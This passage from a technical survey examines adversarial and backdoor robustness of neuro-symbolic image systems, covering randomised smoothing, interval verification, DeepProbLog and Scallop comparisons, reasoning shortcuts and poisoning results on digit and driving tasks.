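where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 1.28. In practice, the researchers estimated these probabilities from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, so each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It covers every attack within the radius, including attacks on the final answer, and gradient masking cannot inflate it.

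CARE's largest test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal. One network identified the animal, others recognised 85 attributes such as "furry", and further outputs placed it in broader groups such as "big cat". A graph network combined these predictions using 1,590 rules, such as "a raccoon is grey". The table gives the share of 500 test images that each system classified correctly with a guarantee, using noise with σ = 1. The multi-task network learned the animals and the extra labels together but did not use the rules.

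| Guaranteed ℓ₂ radius | Best system without rules | Multi-task network | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 51.6% | 87.0% |
| 1.0 | 45.4% | 45.0% | 78.2% |
| 2.0 | 36.0% | 34.0% | 61.8% |

The multi-task result suggests that extra labels alone do not explain the gain. CARE also used a separate network for each attribute, so part of the gain may come from having far more networks. But an ensemble baseline did only slightly better than a single network with the same noise training.

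These guarantees cover only small changes. The photographs have 150,528 colour values, so if the values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ radius of 2.0 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 1.3/255, a third of the usual ImageNet budget.

CARE's results on other data are consistent with error correction. One task was to recognise 50 known five-letter words, out of almost 12 million possible strings. At a radius of 0.5, the rules raised guaranteed accuracy from 24.8% to 73.6%. On road signs, they raised it only from 83.3% to 84.4% at a radius of 0.4, although the higher starting point also left less room for improvement.

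### Verifying the network and the logic together

Formal verification tries to prove that an existing system gives the same answer for every perturbation within a set limit, whereas randomised smoothing changes the system by adding noise. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) apply verification to systems that combine neural networks with probabilistic logic in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They convert the logic into additions, subtractions and multiplications, then attach it to the networks as if it were another layer.

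Their method replaces each pixel with the interval of values it could take and calculates the resulting interval at every later step. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require braking if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability of satisfying them is

P(brake) + P(accelerate) · (1 − P(red light)) · (1 − P(car in front))

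Suppose that perturbations can move P(brake) between 0.6 and 0.8, P(accelerate) between 0.2 and 0.4, P(red light) between 0.5 and 0.7, and P(car in front) between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest value these intervals allow is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606, which is above one half, so the system passes.

The true minimum is 0.612, because P(accelerate) must be 0.4 when P(brake) is 0.6. Interval arithmetic treats the two probabilities as unrelated, so it can fail to verify a robust system, but it never verifies a vulnerable one. An exact calculation may need to check every combination of interval endpoints, of which there are 2ⁿ for n network outputs. Manginas and colleagues prove that a decision version of the problem belongs to a class that is believed to be harder than NP.

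In a test on sums of handwritten digits, their method verified 90.6% of two-digit sums and 76.7% of five-digit sums at a budget of 0.001. A slower method with exact bounds for the logic verified 78.3% of the five-digit sums. The 90.6% and 78.3% figures are close to what one would expect if each digit independently had about a 95.2% chance of being verifiable (0.952² ≈ 0.906 and 0.952⁵ ≈ 0.78). Every combination of digits is valid in this task, so the logic cannot correct a misread digit.

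The driving test used real dashcam images. The detection network was 97.2% accurate and the action network 96.3%.

| ℓ∞ budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

The largest budget is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The intervals become looser as they pass through the networks, so a verified accuracy of 0% does not mean that an attack exists for every image. Verified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, unlike accuracy under an attack. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks to be easier to verify would allow much larger budgets.

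Even a verified image is safe only in a limited sense, because the rules apply to the networks' outputs. If a perturbation makes the first network miss a red light and the second output "accelerate", the formula still gives a probability close to 1 that the system has obeyed the rules.

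## Logic programs on top of neural recognition

The driving system that Manginas and colleagues verified is a *neuro-symbolic system*, in which a recogniser supplies symbols to an explicit logic program or probabilistic model. DeepProbLog and Scallop are programming languages for building such systems. The programmer writes the rules, and the recogniser usually learns from examples labelled only with the final answer. This avoids labelling every symbol, but the training then doesn't check whether the symbols mean what the programmer intended.

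### From two images to a sum

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced their language with the task of adding two handwritten digits. A training example might pair images of a 3 and a 5 with the label 8, without stating which digits they show. The program needs one rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B

In words, the images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and A + B = Z. The recogniser supplies the facts about digits by giving each digit from 0 to 9 a probability. The probability of a sum s is the total over all the pairs of digits that produce it:

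P(s) = Σ P₁(a) · P₂(b), summing over all a and b with a + b = s

Suppose the recogniser gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 2, and the second image 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 6. Then 3 + 5 contributes 0.72 to the probability that the sum is 8, and 2 + 6 contributes 0.02, for a total of 0.74. A sum of 7 has probability 0.18 and a sum of 9 has probability 0.08.

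Every step is an addition or a multiplication, so gradients can pass back through the program. The effect of the first image's reading on the probability of 8 is

∂P(8)/∂P₁(a) = P₂(8 − a)

which is 0.9 for the reading "3" and 0.1 for "2". If the label is 8, training therefore favours "3" much more strongly, because it fits the likely reading of the other image. Backpropagation then carries the gradient into the recogniser's weights. An attacker can carry it further, to the pixels.

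After training on single digits, the same recogniser could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program. Accuracy was somewhat lower because more digits had to be recognised correctly.

An exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation. For example, 6,000 different combinations of five digits add up to 22. Scallop (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) can keep only the k most probable ways of deriving each answer, called "proofs". With k = 1, the probability of 8 in the earlier example would be 0.72, because the program would discard 2 + 6. A setting that needs even less computation takes the smallest probability for "and" and the largest for "or", so the gradient reaches only one of the recogniser's outputs at a time.

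Scallop works best when the programmer knows the rules. In a maze game on a five-by-five grid, a Scallop program won 99.4% of games after 50 training games, while a purely neural player reached 84.9% after 50,000. Li and colleagues point out that their program contains the rules of the game, which the neural player lacked.

### The same recogniser with and without logic

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested whether Scallop makes a network harder to fool. For each task, they trained a neuro-symbolic system and a purely neural one with the same kind of recogniser. The neural system had learned layers in place of the logic program. The tasks included:

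- counting how many of two, three or five handwritten digits are a 3 or a 4;
- classifying CIFAR-10 images from 11 attributes, such as "has wheels";
- identifying 11 kinds of leaf from their shape, margin and texture;
- Pathfinder, which asks whether a dashed curve connects two dots;
- recognising 13 spoken words from their phonemes, the sounds that make up a word.

The attacks were white-box and followed gradients through the whole system, including the logic. The table gives the attack success rate and the resulting accuracy under attack. Each cell gives the neural result first, then the range over neuro-symbolic systems with different values of k.

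| Task | ℓ∞ budget and steps | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 3s and 4s, five images | 0.03, 100 | 97.5% / 98.1–98.5% | 31% / 7–9% | 67% / 89–92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03, 100 | 77.2% / 70.8–71.5% | 97% / 94–97% | 2% / 2–4% |
| Leaves | 0.007, 200 | 86.3% / 80.9–85.0% | 60% / 68–79% | 35% / 18–26% |
| Pathfinder | 0.03, 10 | 72.6% / 72.7–73.4% | 71% / 97–99% | 21% / 1–2% |
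| Speech | 0.001, 200 | 86.2% / 84.8–87.7% | 66% / 81–87% | 29% / 11–16% |

A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255. For speech, the budget limits the change to the sound wave.

The logic helped clearly with counting and made no real difference on CIFAR-10. On the other three tasks, the neuro-symbolic systems were easier to fool. (The paper's text says that the neural model kept the higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but its own figures imply this for only one of the four comparisons.)

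The gap for leaves might change if the systems were retrained. The attack success rates of the three neuro-symbolic systems ranged over 11 points, with no clear trend in k. This spread probably arose in training, because using only the top proof at test time left their results unchanged. The closest of the three was only 8 points worse than the neural system, which is less than the spread.

Richards and colleagues found their largest difference on another task, adding five digits, where the attack success rate was 99% for the neural system and 10–11% for the neuro-symbolic ones. This comparison is unfair because the neural system gave the right sum for only 28% of clean examples. With random digits, a total of 22 is 6,000 times as common as a total of 0, so the system saw few examples of very small or very large sums. Adding two or three digits is a fairer comparison because the systems were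 about equally accurate before the attack. The success rate for two digits was 8% for the neural system and 5% for the neuro-symbolic ones, and for three digits it was 18% and 7%.

#### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Richards and colleagues also tested 15 types of corruption on the digits and 19 on the CIFAR-10 and leaf images, but reported no corruption results for Pathfinder or speech. The table again lists the neural result first.

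| Task | Share of clean accuracy lost | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Counting 3s and 4s, five images | 28% / 13–15% | 70% / 84–85% |
| Adding three digits | 48% / 35% | 50% / 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% / 19–22% | 62% / 55–58% |
| Leaves | 30% / 28–30% | 60% / 56–62% |

On the arithmetic tasks, the neuro-symbolic systems had the same advantage as they did under attack. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of system lost about the same share of their accuracy, but the neuro-symbolic ones finished lower because they started lower. On leaves, the best neuro-symbolic system was about a point more accurate than the neural one, and the other two were less accurate.

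### Why counting was different

Handwritten digits are easy to recognise, so a network that learns to count can fail mainly by misreading digits or by learning a faulty counting rule. A logic program replaces the learned rule. If that explains the gain in robustness, the neuro-symbolic system's robustness should depend only on how well it reads each digit, however many digits there are.

The published figures allow a rough check. If digits fail independently, as in the earlier calculation of how errors add up, the nth root of the accuracy under attack on n images gives an accuracy per image:

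| Images | Neural: whole answer | Neural: per image | Neuro-symbolic, k = 3: whole answer | Neuro-symbolic: per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.0% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 66.9% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 97.8% |

The neuro-symbolic system's accuracy per image hardly changes as the number of images grows, so misread digits can explain roughly its entire loss of accuracy. The neural system's accuracy per image falls, which suggests that its learned rule becomes easier to disturb. The addition task shows the same pattern, with the neuro-symbolic system staying near 97% per image. The calculation is approximate because some misreadings do not affect the answer. For instance, misreading a 7 as a 1 does not change the number of 3s and 4s.

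Results with less training data further support this. With 5% of the training examples and three images to count, the attack success rate was 27% for the neural system and 10% for the neuro-symbolic one. With 25% of the examples, the rates were 12% and 8%. The gap should narrow with more data because the neural system has to learn the rule, while the neuro-symbolic system is given the correct one. More data also improves the recogniser, but it does so in both systems.

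Part of the gain may come from structure that does not require logic. A neural network that produces one number for each image and adds them up would have most of the counting rule built in without Scallop. Richards and colleagues do not report using such a network as a control.

#### When recognition is the weak part

On CIFAR-10, the logic program applies simple rules to attributes that are hard to read from the images. It identifies each class by a fixed combination of attributes, but some combinations differ in only one. A car and a ship differ only in "has wheels", a cat and a dog only in "has retractable claws", and a deer and a horse only in "has antlers". In the terms of the previous section, the smallest distance between classes is 1, so the program cannot correct even one misread attribute.

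Some of these attributes are also invisible in many photographs. Cats normally keep their claws in, and Richards and colleagues note that an aeroplane in flight may have its wheels retracted. The recogniser then has to infer the attribute from whatever else in the image predicts it, as an ordinary classifier would.

Leaf shape, margin and texture are visible, but one network predicts all three, so a perturbation can disturb them together. The speech system predicts one of 24 phonemes for each of six positions. Different words should usually differ in several phonemes, which could allow some errors to be corrected, but the attack success rate was still 15 to 21 points higher with the logic than without it. The two speech systems were also trained with different loss functions, so the logic may not be the only cause.

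The speech system handled differences between speakers better with a large k. At k = 20, its accuracy differed by 2.6 points between speakers from well-represented and poorly represented groups, compared with 6.5 points for the neural system. At k = 3, the speech system's difference was 11.2 points.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

The counting result would be weak evidence of robustness if the logic had only kept useful gradients from reaching PGD, as routing apparently did in capsule networks. Scallop discards proofs, and no gradient flows back through a discarded proof. With k = 1 in the earlier example, raising the first image's probability of "2" appears to have no effect on the probability that the sum is 8.

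This probably did not matter much, for two reasons. First, attacks through Scallop succeeded on 94% to 99% of correctly classified examples in CIFAR-10 and Pathfinder, so the logic layer does not generally stop them. PGD can also lower the probability of 8 by lowering the probability of "3", which still has a gradient. Second, when Richards and colleagues reduced k to 1 at test time, attack success on the three-image arithmetic tasks barely changed. If discarding proofs had been blocking the attack, discarding more of them should have reduced its success rate.

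This evidence does not rule out gradient masking on the digits. The recogniser was probably far more confident there than on CIFAR-10, and very confident outputs can shrink gradients until they round to zero. As with slots, an adaptive attacker could avoid this problem by attacking the raw scores, for example by pushing a 9 towards a 4. Richards and colleagues report neither this kind of attack nor AutoAttack results. The neuro-symbolic figure of 89% to 92% is therefore an upper bound. For a fair comparison, the same attack would also have to be run on the neural system's features.

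The advantage would probably shrink or disappear at a larger perturbation budget, such as 0.11. At 0.03, nearly all digits were still read correctly after the attack. Chen and Zhao's digit recogniser misread the attacked digit almost every time at 0.11, and a counting program cannot correct a 9 that has been misread as a 4.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Pathfinder shows how a neuro-symbolic system can give correct answers without using its symbols as intended. The images are 32 by 32 pixels. The recogniser gives the probability of a dot in each of the 1,024 pixels and of a connection between the two pixels in each of the 1,984 neighbouring pairs. The program answers "yes" if it can trace a path of connections from one dot to another.

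Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs and found that the systems used the same small region every time and switched a single dot on or off, rather than following the dots and curves in the image. For example, if one dot and a short path beside it are always present, the program answers "yes" when a second dot is added at the end of the path and "no" when it is removed. In that case, the recogniser has already determined whether the curve connects the dots, and the logic only passes on the result.

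Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study this problem, which they call *reasoning shortcuts*. They define a shortcut as an assignment of symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true contents of the images. Measuring accuracy alone cannot reveal a shortcut, and training on more examples of the same kind does not remove it.

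#### Counting the shortcuts

Let g be the true description of a scene, β(g) the answer that the rules give for it, and α(g) the description that the recogniser produces instead. The recogniser fits the training answers perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Marconato and colleagues count the functions α that satisfy this condition. One of them is the correct reading, and all the others are shortcuts.

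One of their examples is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. There are four possible scenes: neither, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The recogniser must describe the empty scene correctly, because no other description lets the car go. It can give each of the other three scenes any of the three descriptions that mean "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every stop-or-go decision right, of which 26 are shortcuts because they describe at least one scene wrongly.

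In one shortcut, the recogniser labels every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops whenever it should. But if a designer reuses the recogniser in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when a pedestrian is in the road. The new rule is a kind of distribution shift that the original test would not have covered.

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the loss and the design of the recogniser. Changing any of these can reduce their number:

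- Suppose the system must also learn a second task, in which the vehicle stops only for pedestrians. The recogniser can then no longer confuse a lone red light with a pedestrian, and 3 of the 26 shortcuts remain. All three involve errors about the light when a pedestrian is present.
- If the system must also be able to reconstruct each scene, different scenes need different descriptions. With the original rule, this leaves 5 shortcuts.
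- Labelling the lights and pedestrians in every training image removes them all, but at a cost that these systems were meant to avoid.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview, describes preventing shortcuts without much labelling as an open problem. It also points out that shortcuts undermine formal verification. A proof that a car stops for every "pedestrian" is of little use if the recogniser labels pedestrians as something else.

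Adding digits leaves much less room for shortcuts. Suppose one recogniser handles each image separately and always reads the digit a as f(a). If the training data include pairs of equal digits, f(a) + f(a) must equal 2a, so f(a) = a and every reading is correct. A recogniser that received both images at once could still swap the two digits, since 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same sum.

#### Do shortcuts make a system easier to attack?

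Richards and colleagues link the attack's 97% to 99% success rate to the Pathfinder shortcut. The shortcut does help an attacker, because switching one dot on or off is easier than altering a whole path. But a system with this shortcut is in effect an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, like the neural system, which the attack fooled only 71% of the time. The shortcut therefore does not explain why the neural system was so much harder to fool.

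Some of the difference may come from the attack, which ran for only ten steps because the neuro-symbolic system was slow to evaluate. A longer attack could raise the neural system's 71% but could hardly raise the other figures. Training the same program with correct dots and paths would better test whether the shortcut caused the weakness.

The results on counting 3s and 4s also suggest that not every shortcut is harmful under attack. A recogniser could swap 3 with 4, or call every other digit 7, and still get every count right. If it reads each image separately, about 67 million ways of labelling the ten digits (2² × 8⁸) give correct counts, but only one labels every digit correctly. The neuro-symbolic system was still the more robust of the two on this task. All these labellings separate 3s and 4s from the other digits, which is all the count requires, whereas the Pathfinder shortcut bypassed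 the rule altogether.

### Poisoned training data

All the attacks described so far alter the images given to a trained system. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker instead tampers with the training data, adding a trigger such as a small patch to some images and giving them false labels. A system trained on this data behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, compared DeepProbLog with neural networks that used the same image encoder. They poisoned 10% of the training examples with one of four kinds of trigger. In their multiplication task, the system multiplies a digit in an image by a known number that the attacker cannot change.

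When the attacker's target answer was 13, DeepProbLog never output it, because no two single digits multiply to 13. The neural network output 13 in 60% to 89% of cases with the three triggers that worked on this task. When the target was 0, DeepProbLog output it in 91% to nearly 100% of cases, about as often as the neural network. The trigger only had to make the recogniser classify the digit as 0, since 0 times anything is 0.

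The results for driving were similar. Triggers made the neural network choose the contradictory action "forward and stop" in 42% to nearly 100% of cases, but never made DeepProbLog choose it. Both were about equally vulnerable when the attacker wanted a permitted action, such as driving forward. When the attacker would accept any wrong answer, the logic generally gave little protection, although it helped with multiplication.

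The logic did not stop the recogniser from learning the trigger. Even with 1% of the examples poisoned, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster in its internal features. The rules only determined which answers the false reading could produce. Corallo and colleagues measure this by the *reachability* of a target answer t:

R(t) = max over readings z of the share of known numbers c for which z and c give t

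In the addition task, a trigger that always produces the reading 5 gives the answer 9 only when the known number is 4, which happens in about one case in ten. In tests, DeepProbLog gave the target answer 9 about 10% of the time with each of the four triggers.

This limit applies to a fixed trigger, not to perturbations at test time. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image can choose a different reading each time, such as 5 when the known number is 4 and 2 when it is 7, so the answer 9 is always possible. The only targets neither attacker can produce are those that no reading gives, such as 13 in multiplication.

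### Answering questions about a scene

Visual question answering uses more of a neuro-symbolic system than counting does, because different questions need different objects, attributes and relations. Scallop has programs for two such tasks, CLEVR and VQAR. In CLEVR, which consists of rendered scenes of simple solids, one network describes the objects and their relations, another turns the question into a small program, and Scallop runs that program on the description. VQAR uses real photographs and provides each question as a program, and Scallop can also use general facts such as "a giraffe is an animal".

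Li and colleagues compared their program's accuracy on these tasks with that of earlier systems. On CLEVR, it did about as well as systems designed specifically for that task. These results do not measure robustness to noise or attack. Richards and colleagues left visual question answering to future work and suggested it might reveal larger differences than their image classification tasks did.

A misread object does no harm if the answer does not depend on it. Confusion between other digits, for example, does not affect a count of 3s and 4s. In VQAR, general knowledge could make other errors harmless too. If the recogniser labels a giraffe as a horse, a search for animals would still find it, but a search for giraffes would not. Broad questions should therefore be less sensitive to recognition errors than specific ones.

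The scene-graph experiments described earlier suggest that recognition would be the main weakness under noise, since those systems lost most of their score on corrupted images when they had to label the objects themselves. An attacker who knows that the question is "What colour is the cube?" may need to disturb only one object, or even one attribute, to change the answer. An attacker who does not know the question has to falsify much more of the scene to be confident of changing the answer.
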